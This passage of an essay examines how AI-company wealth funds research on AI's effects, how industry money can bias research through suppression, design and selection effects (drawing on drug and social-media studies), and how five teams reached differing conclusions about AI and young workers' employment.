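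Anthropic's filing gives reasons for both worry and reassurance. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, which the company would owe even if its revenue fell short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, but found $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. He noted that the founders' control rests largely on one special share, so they should have less reason to keep their ordinary shares.

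The research could continue even if valuations fell, because it costs so little compared with its funders' assets. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million programme equals 0.15 percent of the foundation's assets. If OpenAI lost 90 percent of its value, the foundation would still have almost $17 billion, more than 60 times the programme's cost. It would need to find a buyer for some shares and want to continue the programme.

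Smaller organisations are in more danger. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruist causes, collapsed in 2022 and left grantees without money they had expected. An institute that hires ten people this winter because it expects gifts from Anthropic's staff could be in trouble after one bad year, long before the OpenAI Foundation was affected. Funders could prevent much of this by selling shares early and paying several years of a grant in advance.

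TNW's point about timing also depends on why the shares fall. If they fall because investors decide that AI can do less than they thought, there may be less to scrutinise. If they fall after a serious accident, more scrutiny would be needed at a time when donors had less money. The second case is a good reason for some of the money to come from governments, or from endowments that own few AI shares.

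### Should donors be doing this at all?

Berger told Smith that creating guardrails for AI is "a really natural role for philanthropy to play", because government is slow. He added that you don't necessarily want companies to regulate themselves. He said the AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff. Donors can train experts now for regulators to hire later.

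He also thinks philanthropy should help people whom markets and elections leave out. People who would benefit from a malaria vaccine, for example, cannot vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. He sees large-scale philanthropy as an extension of ordinary giving, in which people spend their own money on their own idea of a good world.

Reich does not accept that last step. He calls big philanthropy "the direction of private assets toward public influence" and thinks a democracy should scrutinise it like any other power. He imagined Bill Gates seeing a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising and deciding to launch a pilot in the United States. Reich said he also has ideas about education while exercising, but not the money to act on them. He doesn't see why taxpayers should subsidise a rich person's self-expression either. He thinks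 the danger increases as donors get closer to changing public policy, and much of the research on AI's effects is aimed at public policy.

Reich sees a role for foundations. He was on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell when Coefficient split off from it, and he recommends Coefficient to new donors. He thinks foundations should pay for long experiments that a democratic government can then adopt or reject. Berger agrees that experiments are valuable but thinks the role of philanthropy is much wider, because governments and markets underfund so many public goods.

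Reich's standard seems better for research on AI and jobs. Berger's case is strong for risks that few voters think about and for people who have no vote, but American workers do vote, and the Labor Department already has a duty to find out how AI affects them. The government is late but not structurally indifferent, so donors should build projects that it can take over. The Real-Time Population Survey is a good candidate. Its new grant covers three years, after which a federal statistical agency could run the survey permanently with public money and a larger sample.

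## Does the source of money change what researchers find?

In medicine, the source of money does change what researchers find, on average. Trials that drug companies pay for favour the companies' products more often than other trials do, and researchers have documented the difference since the 1990s. The best comparable data on technology companies covers social media. It shows which researchers have ties to the companies and which topics they study, but not whether their conclusions differ from those of other researchers.

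A company can influence research without anyone faking data, by suppressing a result, shaping a study's design, choosing which researchers to support, or drawing attention to the results it likes.

### Suppression, design and attention

Suppression is the hardest form of influence to detect from outside. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Exxon, which accurately forecast global warming in the late 1970s and chose not to disclose its forecasts. The paper's technology cases are more contested. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company hid research on risks to children who use its virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. The paper also states that Google fired the AI researcher Timnit Gebru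 after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models. Google said she had resigned.

These technology cases became public through leaks or departures, as did the dispute at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman and colleagues infer from the leaks that much more research was probably suppressed. They may be right, but nobody can estimate how much from a handful of leaks.

Design is easier to examine, because a published paper describes it. Researchers decide what to measure, for how long, and how strong a result must be before they treat it as real. In one study of wellbeing, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as significant if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10 percent of the time. Meta's 2020 election study with outside academics used a stricter test. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 percent among people who left the platform, a result that chance alone would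 produce 1.5 percent of the time. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised that probability to 7.6 percent, and the researchers called the result not significant. It would have been significant under the wellbeing study's 10 percent threshold. The correction is good practice in a study with many outcomes, so this isn't evidence of bad faith. But someone who read only the two conclusions would think that Meta's platform made people happier and had no effect on how they voted.

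Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures during the election study that reduced the amount of harmful content, and the academics' first papers did not mention them. A team from the University of Massachusetts Amherst later argued that changes to Facebook's algorithm probably explained one of the project's results. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, the original authors conceded that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, but insisted that the results still hold. The academics needed Meta's approval for every experimental design, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, and they couldn't control the platform they were measuring.

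A company can also leave researchers alone and promote the work it likes. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how tobacco companies shared independent research that supported their position, and also funded more research but published the results selectively. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how companies can mislead people by funding and sharing accurate research. Coca-Cola, for example, has paid for a lot of research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but people who hear about it often enough may underestimate sugar's role. An AI company could do something similar by publicising research on workers' lack of training, which is also a real problem, while legislators are asking about its products.

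### The selection effect

Funding can change the share of studies that find harm without changing any researcher's results. Suppose a hundred honest researchers each complete one study a year on whether a product harms people. Fifty use a method that finds harm 60 percent of the time, and fifty use one that finds it 20 percent of the time, so 40 of the hundred studies find harm. A company then gives the second group enough money to double its output. The first group still finds harm in 30 of its 50 studies, and the second now finds it in 20 of its 100. The share of studies that find harm falls from 40 percent to 50 out of 150, or 33 percent.

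This is a selection effect, a bias in a whole body of research caused by funders supporting some honest researchers, methods or topics more than others. The bias can also grow. If new researchers learn their methods from existing ones in proportion to how much each publishes, two-thirds of the next generation will use the second method. If the company keeps doubling that group's output, only 28 percent of studies will find harm.

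Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, tested the idea with a computer simulation. Twenty researchers repeatedly choose between two treatments, run trials of whichever they think is better, and update their beliefs from their own and their colleagues' results. One treatment works 50 percent of the time and the other 45 percent, but each researcher's method has a different slight bias, so some honestly see the worse treatment doing better. A company that sells the worse treatment pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes that treatment look good enough. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement is most likely to inherit a productive colleague's method.

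Even small amounts of company money made the group of researchers significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment. The effect occurs only when researchers use different methods, the field rewards output, and the company can choose whom to fund. When all the researchers used the same method, the company had no basis for choosing among them.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company could know in advance how often a scientist's method would produce the results it wants. In their own model, the company has to learn this from each scientist's record, and the company could still move the group to the wrong answer. An essay on idealised models in a *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* treats Holman and Bruner's simulation as a counterexample to the belief that money biases science by corrupting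 researchers. That is about the right weight to give it, because a simulation of twenty imaginary scientists can show that bias can arise among honest people but not how often it does.

Holman and Bruner also describe a real case, in which doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats because they believed this would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the theory in 1979, warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and the researchers around him judged them by whether patients survived, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies mostly funded researchers who used this faster method, and those researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Scientists without company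 money gradually adopted the method too. In 1989 the investigators in a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth's views were the same before and after he worked with the companies. After Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Many company-funded researchers then helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, which is evidence against the idea that the companies had bought their loyalty.

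In the heart-drug case, everyone now knows which method was right, but the invented example doesn't specify this. If the method that finds harm 20 percent of the time is more accurate, the company's money brings the published record closer to the truth, but only by luck, because the company picks researchers whose results suit it.

Public money doesn't automatically correct the problem. Suppose a research council in the example pays for 50 more studies and gives them all to the most productive researchers, who are now the company's grantees. The share of studies that find harm falls again, to 30 percent. If the council had divided the 50 studies equally between the two groups, the share would have risen to 35 percent. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, a public funder that rewarded productivity made researchers as a whole less reliable unless it ignored company-funded work when judging applicants.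 Research councils that favour people with established records, as many do, may therefore unintentionally increase the effect of a company's choices about whom to fund.

Research on AI's effects roughly meets the three conditions. An economist who times people doing tasks with AI will probably report good news more often than one who follows laid-off workers, and both can be honest. AI companies also choose many of their grantees themselves. It is much less clear whether they choose them based on the results they expect. Microsoft funded a researcher from a critical institute, which is some evidence that they don't always do so.

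### The evidence from drug research

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has measured the overall effect of company sponsorship in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combines 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The results are risk ratios, where 1 would mean no difference:

| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
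|---|---|---|---|
| Results favourable on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | Low |
| Results favourable on harm | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | Not rated in the summary |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harm is too uncertain to be much use, because its interval ranges from a large reduction to almost a tripling.

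The sponsored studies were at least as rigorous by the usual standards. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference in how the studies assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and sponsored studies did better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). So a government that relied on a standard quality checklist would miss whatever causes the difference in results.

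The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called it "definitive evidence" of bias (Medical Xpress, *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017). That is a little too strong, because sponsors weren't assigned to trials at random. Companies may pay mainly for trials of products they have good reason to expect to work, and they would then get more favourable results even if every trial were fair. This explanation works less well for the conclusions that didn't match the results, and it can't account for selective publication. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) describes this in antidepressant research, where companies' positive trials were much more likely than their negative ones to be published in journals, and some were published more than once.

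Sismondo also gives a reason not to apply Cochrane's ratios directly to a professor with a Google grant. Drug companies and their contractors usually design, run and analyse the trials the companies sponsor, and often draft the papers. About 70 to 75 percent of the companies' spending on trials goes to contract research firms rather than to independent researchers. This arrangement is closer to an AI company's in-house research than to an unrestricted grant.

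The degree of company involvement may matter even among sponsored trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by companies, and in 80 percent of those that also had other funders. The comparison included no independent trials, so it is hard to know how far the 80 percent is from normal.

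### Ties in social media research

Social media research resembles AI research in that the companies control most of the data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for disclosable ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. A disclosable tie is funding, employment or collaboration within the last three to five years, depending on the journal, that the journal's rules would require an author to declare.

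| Group | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% | 5–12% |
| Papers that declared a competing interest | 13% | 10–17% |
| Papers in which a reader could identify a company tie | 20% | 15–25% |
| Papers with a disclosable tie | 49% | 43–55% |
| Papers that declared no competing interests but had a disclosable tie (of 227) | 42% | 36–49% |
| Authors with a disclosable tie | 21% | 19–23% |
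| Academic editors with a disclosable tie (of 80) | 34% | 23–43% |

About half of the papers had a company tie, but only one in five disclosed one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) mention several authors who disclosed company funding and still declared no competing interests, which suggests that many researchers don't think such ties are relevant. Dishonesty is therefore probably not the main reason for the missing disclosures.

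Most authors had no tie, but a paper counted as tied if at least one of its authors had one. The companies concentrated their support on a few people. For each author, the researchers added up the years of funding from, or collaboration with, each company. The average author had a total of 1.27 years and the highest total was 33, while the top tenth of authors had 79 percent of all the years counted. Authors with three or more papers in these journals were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did.

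Some editors had ties too, and those who handled more social media papers were more likely to have them. None of the published papers disclosed an editor's tie. Of the papers that editors with ties handled, 11 percent were by the editors' current or recent co-authors. The researchers found no editor without ties who handled a paper by a current or recent co-author. Two-thirds of all the papers had an author or an editor with a tie.

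The researchers also estimate that 80 percent of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This is their weakest number because reviewers are usually anonymous, so the estimate depends on 82 who agreed to have their names published and who may not be typical.

Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the others, including citations, news stories and mentions in policy documents. Ties were unusually common in research on the sharing of misinformation, which often tests how people respond to false headlines, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, or how a network's structure affects what spreads on it. This balance might well suit companies that would rather have the public think about users' choices than about product design.

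### Does a tie mean influence?

The most common tie was past collaboration. A sociologist who wrote one paper with a Microsoft employee two years earlier counts the same as one who depends on Meta grants, even if the new paper is about X. The 49 percent is therefore the share of papers with a link to a company, and companies may have influenced a much smaller share.

On the other hand, the count misses many ties. When the researchers compared public records with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which companies had funded the editors. Shareholdings, consulting and unrestricted gifts often don't appear in public records. The 49 percent therefore probably understates how common ties are, although it probably overstates their influence.

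Better data could explain much of the extra attention. The University of Utah's *The elephant in the room for science communication* notes that working with a company can give academics more complete data, but with a built-in conflict of interest. Journals and reporters would be interested in a study of millions of users whoever paid for it. Companies may also seek out researchers who are already famous. Large teams might also get more attention, and they are more likely to include at least one person with a company tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of data access from the effects of company publicity or the researchers' own qualities.

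The difference in topics is also an association. Companies may have changed what researchers wanted to study, or they may have supported people who already cared about misinformation. They were also under heavy public pressure to act on false news, so some of the money may have been a response to critics. Research on mental health fits poorly with the theory that companies steer academics away from topics that could harm them. A social media company has an obvious reason to worry about that research, yet ties were about as common there as in the whole sample.

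Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not compare the papers' findings, so they don't know whether authors with ties report less harm. They call for research on this.

Outsiders can't easily check the study either. The researchers describe their statistical methods in detail but have withheld their data and code because these would identify individuals. They do disclose their own links to technology companies, including accommodation that Google and Meta paid for at two conferences. Cailin O'Connor co-wrote both Bak-Coleman papers, *Industrial Distraction* and the work on the tobacco strategy. Justin Bruner co-wrote the tobacco strategy work and the original selection model. Much of this literature therefore comes from a small group of people who probably share some assumptions, and a selection effect could arise there too.

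### What would a study of AI research need?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite three studies that suggest extensive company influence in computer science. One, by Bosten and Kleinberg, examines conflicts of interest in research on language processing, the field behind chatbots. Another, by Giziński and colleagues, examines large technology companies' influence on AI research. But these findings may not apply to economists and political scientists, who publish in different journals and have different funders.

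For research on AI's economic and social effects, the best-known evidence is individual cases, such as the departures from OpenAI and Brad Carson's second-hand account of blocked papers. These cases show that some insiders believe companies interfere, but not how often it happens or whether funded research reaches different conclusions on average.

The comparison with drugs also breaks down because an AI company's preferred result is harder to identify than a drug company's. An AI company may welcome a finding that its product can do a junior programmer's job, because employers will buy it, or a finding that nobody has lost a job, because legislators will worry less. Researchers would therefore have to decide in advance which findings suit which company. They could ask investors and legislative staff to rate short summaries of possible findings before anyone looked at who funded each study.

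A good study would also need:

- A full list of the research on each question, including working papers and think tank reports, because policymakers often read these long before a journal article appears.
- Dated records of every kind of tie, from CVs as well as public databases. Data access, computing credits and advisory posts should count separately from cash.
- Readers who judge each paper's findings without knowing its authors, and who compare only papers on the same question. They should also check whether the conclusions match the results, as Cochrane's reviewers did.
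- Each researcher's work from before and after the funding. If funded economists were already more optimistic and did not change, selection is a better explanation than pressure.
- A record of projects that never produced a paper. OpenAI has named the 14 projects in its Economic Research Exchange, so anyone can check in two years' time which of them published.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose half of independent papers reported findings a company would like, and company support raised this share by as much as in Cochrane's review. Researchers would then need about 210 independent papers and 210 company-supported ones for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. A narrow subject such as entry-level hiring probably doesn't have that many papers yet, so a first study would have to combine several questions.

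A stronger test would need the funders' help. If several AI companies shared the scores they gave to grant applicants, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. A difference in their later findings would be good evidence that the money itself had an effect. Researchers could test for a selection effect by comparing the winners' earlier work with that of all applicants.

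## Who holds the data, and what does the argument over entry-level jobs show?

Five teams have studied whether AI explains the weak hiring of young Americans. They work at Stanford, Google, Anthropic, the Budget Lab at Yale University and the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), the think tank that published the Google economists' article. Their dispute is a small test of whether researchers' conclusions follow their employers' interests, but much of the disagreement arises because they used different data.

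### What the main sources cover

| Source | Who holds the records | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Anthropic, which publishes summaries | Use of Claude, matched to work tasks | Other companies' models; what the user's employer does |
| OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use | OpenAI | Consumer use, much of it for work | Most of what firms do with AI |
| ADP payroll records | ADP | Jobs and pay at client firms with over 26 million workers | The self-employed; most very small firms |
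| Current Population Survey | US government; open to anyone | A monthly sample of households | Small groups, such as programmers aged 22 to 25 |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | US Census Bureau | A national sample of firms | Which workers gain or lose |
| Real-Time Population Survey | University and Federal Reserve economists | Workers' own accounts of their AI use | Employers' decisions |
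| Ramp's spending records | Ramp, an expense management company | What its clients pay for AI | Free tools; firms that aren't clients |
| Lightcast job adverts | Lightcast | About 3.3 million US adverts a month | Who gets hired, if anyone |

Even estimates of how common AI use is differ between sources. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, compares several estimates. The Census Bureau finds that about 20 percent of firms use AI. More than 40 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey use it at work, and more than 50 percent of Ramp's clients pay for it.

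Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. If one firm with 91 employees uses AI and nine firms with one employee each don't, 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 91 percent of the employees work at a firm that does. Ramp's clients also include unusually many technology firms. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "to produce goods and services", so a bank that used it to draft internal memos could reasonably have answered no.

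AI companies have the only direct record of what people ask a model to do. Anthropic's *Economic Research* page describes its index as covering "every sector of the economy", but the index covers only the use of Claude. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) reports that a language model could help to authorise prescription refills, but that the company's economists had not seen Claude do it. Anthropic can't tell from its own records whether pharmacies use another company's model for this or no AI at all.

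The Real-Time Population Survey, run by economists at Vanderbilt, Harvard and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, avoids that problem by asking workers directly. According to Reason (2025), the St. Louis Fed has used it to compare AI adoption with unemployment, so researchers can study the connection without an AI company's permission. But the survey depends on workers knowing when they are using AI, and that is getting harder to know as employers build it into ordinary software.

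### The job that disappears between two records

Pamela Mishkin objects that usage data can't show an employer redesigning work to remove a job. Her objection applies to even the most complete records of conversations.

Suppose an insurer pays a contractor's staff to sort claims. A manager at the insurer asks a chatbot to help draw up a new procedure. Three months later, an AI agent sorts the claims and the insurer has cancelled the contract. The usage records might contain the manager's questions and the agent's work, but they would not link either to the cancelled contract. The contractor's staff might never have used AI themselves.

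Payroll records would show the job losses, but researchers might still not connect them with AI. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), EIG's own study, describes a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks, so the firm gives that worker some of the others' tasks and employs fewer people. The person who loses their job worked in an occupation that AI could hardly perform. A study comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones would count that loss in the less exposed group, even though AI caused it.

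Researchers can't rely on employers to explain layoffs, either. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, said chief executives have good reason to blame AI for layoffs, because they may otherwise have to admit that they managed badly (Rogelberg, 2026, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*).

The best remedy is to observe firms before and after they adopt AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses Ramp's records to study firms that substitute AI for labour. It notes that earlier research on workers and job adverts could not observe this substitution. So far, such studies have produced conflicting results. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, contrasts a study that found falling employment of young workers at US firms adopting AI with a Danish study that found no difference in entry-level hiring. The first identified adopters from their job adverts and the second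 from surveys of workers, so they may have measured different things. A Ramp study cited by SIEPR found that employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI for business use, but growing firms may also be the ones that can afford AI.

### How the Stanford study works

ADP's payroll records show who works where each month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, so that ADP gaining or losing a client wouldn't look like hiring or firing. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The researchers then ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into five groups.

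Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if they had kept pace, or 19 percent fewer.

Older workers in the exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall, which is evidence against a general collapse in demand for, say, software. The decline came from reduced hiring, not from people losing their jobs, and was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

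The researchers also compare workers within the same firm, to control for shocks that hit some firms harder than others. If high interest rates lead a bank to cut all its hiring by a tenth, hiring of young programmers and young security guards falls by the same proportion, and the comparison shows no gap. A gap appears only if hiring changes more in one occupation than in the other. This control can't rule out every cause other than AI. The bank might, for example, cut programmers first because it has postponed a new app.

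The results persist when the researchers exclude technology firms or computing occupations, and when they account for how many people in an occupation work from home. Adjusting for education weakens the results much more. In the sample that goes back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant.

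Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat those two figures as a range. If graduates are struggling for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is better. But AI may be hurting graduates because it can reproduce what they learned from books. In that case, the control would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

### The August 2026 update

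The shortfall grew by four percentage points, from 15 percent in data up to July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The 13 percent in the first version of the paper isn't comparable with these figures because it came from the comparison within firms. The researchers have since switched to the simpler calculation for their headline figure.

They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

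The new version is more cautious, although its headline number is larger. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues called their findings consistent with AI beginning to have a "significant and disproportionate impact on entry-level workers". They now call the findings descriptive facts and decline to estimate how much of the pattern AI caused. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also concede that the comparison within firms has become more sensitive to technical choices. Chandar had earlier relied on that comparison to rule out a variety of other explanations.

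A larger problem is that the gap almost disappears in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind those in the least exposed fifth in ADP's records, but only 2.2 points behind in the survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average, with too many manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. The researchers trace the difference between the two sources mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised population weights in the survey.

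That could mean the payroll data exaggerate a small national effect, or the survey is too imprecise to detect a large one. Research by a Census Bureau economist somewhat supports the second explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that it found broadly similar patterns by age and industry in government administrative records, which don't depend on who uses ADP.

### Google's answer: interest rates

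Iscenko and Curto Millet studied 238 million US job adverts from September 2019 to August 2025, collected by the company Lightcast. Job adverts should change before employment does. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

The two Google economists also doubt that firms could have reacted so fast. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses. Companies across the country are unlikely to have redesigned their work by then around a chatbot that often made things up.

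They argue that a hiring freeze affecting all ages equally can look as if it targets the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop all hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and nobody replaces the 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues move up into it. Job adverts fit this account, as those for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

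This weakens the Stanford comparison with older workers, but it doesn't explain why hiring fell most in exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet suggest industry as the explanation. They regard information, finance and professional services as especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing, and about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in those industries.

The Stanford team tested that explanation using estimates of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates, from a 2020 paper by Zens and two colleagues. Controlling for these left the 18-point gap almost unchanged. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same paper in support of the interest-rate explanation, because it found that workers whose tasks are easy to automate suffer more when rates rise. The estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues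 admit. They may not show how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs.

Google's economists were at least partly right about the timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledged that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 in their within-firm comparison. They attributed the earlier fall at least partly to causes other than AI.

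Interest rates explain the later years much less well, because they stabilised and then fell while the shortfall among young workers kept growing. The Google article's data end in August 2025, so they cover less of this divergence. SIEPR's reviewers, who include a former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, also consider other causes plausible for the decline around 2022, but find AI a more plausible cause by 2024. (Brynjolfsson is a senior fellow at SIEPR, though he did not write the review.) Higher interest rates probably started the decline, and AI is a reasonable but unproven explanation for why it has continued.

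### Why the other teams found less

The Yale Budget Lab asked whether the American labour market as a whole was changing unusually fast. Its researchers, including Molly Kinder, then at Brookings, used official surveys to track the mix of occupations. beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reproduces their main findings from October 2025. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI was in wide use. They also found no sign that unemployment was related to AI exposure. Rogelberg reported in February 2026 that a later edition again found stability.

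This is compatible with the Stanford result because that result concerns a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed young workers removes less than 0.7 percent of all jobs in the sample. A loss that small could easily fail to show up in a measure of the whole labour market, even if AI had caused all of it.

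EIG's study came out shortly before Stanford's. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households, according to HSJ Chronicle's *A reality check on the AI jobs hysteria*. From 2022 to early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers weren't leaving the labour force or moving to safer occupations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with five measures of exposure, two of which showed a small rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

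SIEPR's reviewers have since extended EIG's calculation to 2026. The increases since 2022 are 0.77 points for the most exposed workers and 0.85 for the least exposed. The increases are still similar, but the exposed group no longer has a clear advantage. This change may be noise, but it is worth watching.

Anthropic's economists also used the Current Population Survey, combined with their own records of how people use Claude. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent whose tasks hardly appear in those records. Unemployment had not risen noticeably faster in the exposed group. The smallest difference their method could detect was about one percentage point, so it would have detected a recession confined to office workers but not a gradual worsening of graduates' job prospects.

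Unemployment is a poor measure for graduates anyway. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, and someone who has never had one doesn't appear in any occupation. A graduate who gives up and goes back to university isn't unemployed at all. The Anthropic team therefore also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Each month about 2 percent started one in an unexposed occupation, and that rate held steady. The rate for exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. This is the barely significant 14 percent decline, and workers over 25 had no equivalent. (The first version of the chart had the labels of the two groups reversed, which Anthropic corrected within days, as TechInformed reported.)

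The choice between relative and absolute numbers can also change the apparent answer. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young workers in exposed jobs with those in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. In the household survey, young exposed workers are roughly an eighth behind by this measure, though their actual number has hardly changed. It could therefore be accurate to report both that young programmers are falling behind and that there are as many of them as before.

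### Do the conclusions follow the interests?

| Team | Employer | Funder | Owner of the data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Stanford University | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, whose backers include Google and Microsoft | ADP; Anthropic for types of AI use | Young workers in exposed jobs are 19 percent behind; no widespread displacement; cause unproven |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Google | No outside funder named | Lightcast | Interest rates are the most plausible cause so far |
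| Yale Budget Lab | Yale; one author then at Brookings | None named in Rogelberg's article | US government | No major disruption across the economy |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | EIG | None named in the main text | US government | No meaningful effect visible |
| Anthropic's economists | Anthropic | No outside funder named | Anthropic and US government | No clear rise in unemployment; tentative sign of slower hiring of the young |

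Where the table has no funder, the team may still have one. The salaries of the Google and Anthropic economists come from their employers.

Whether an organisation sells AI doesn't reliably predict whether it finds that AI costs jobs. Google's article was reassuring, as self-interest would suggest, but Anthropic also sells AI, and its report, like Stanford's, pointed to slower hiring for the young and no similar decline for anyone else. Yale and EIG, which don't sell AI, were closer to Google's view. Anthropic may gain from making its product sound powerful, but so would Google, so that motive alone doesn't explain why the two companies differ.

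The five teams' findings on AI and jobs varied with the data they used and the question they asked. Those that examined the whole workforce found little effect, while the two that counted jobs or new hires among young workers in occupations exposed to AI found a decline. None of the five found widespread displacement.

Chandar's own work comes closest to a controlled comparison, because he studied exposed jobs with two datasets. A few months before the Stanford paper, he used the Current Population Survey and found no major disruption. He told Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, that the survey includes too few young software engineers to draw many conclusions about them, and that ADP's millions of records solved this problem. He changed his view after getting better data on young workers, but he still thinks the effect on total employment is small.

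Five teams are too few to rule out influence. Google's economists thank Ruth Porat and Kent Walker, two of the company's most senior executives, for comments on their article. This doesn't show that either of them changed the argument, but executives this senior don't normally comment on academic papers. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) thank Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and also Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, who gave feedback on an earlier version. Getting comments from people who disagree with you is a good habit, but it also makes the five teams less separate than the table suggests.

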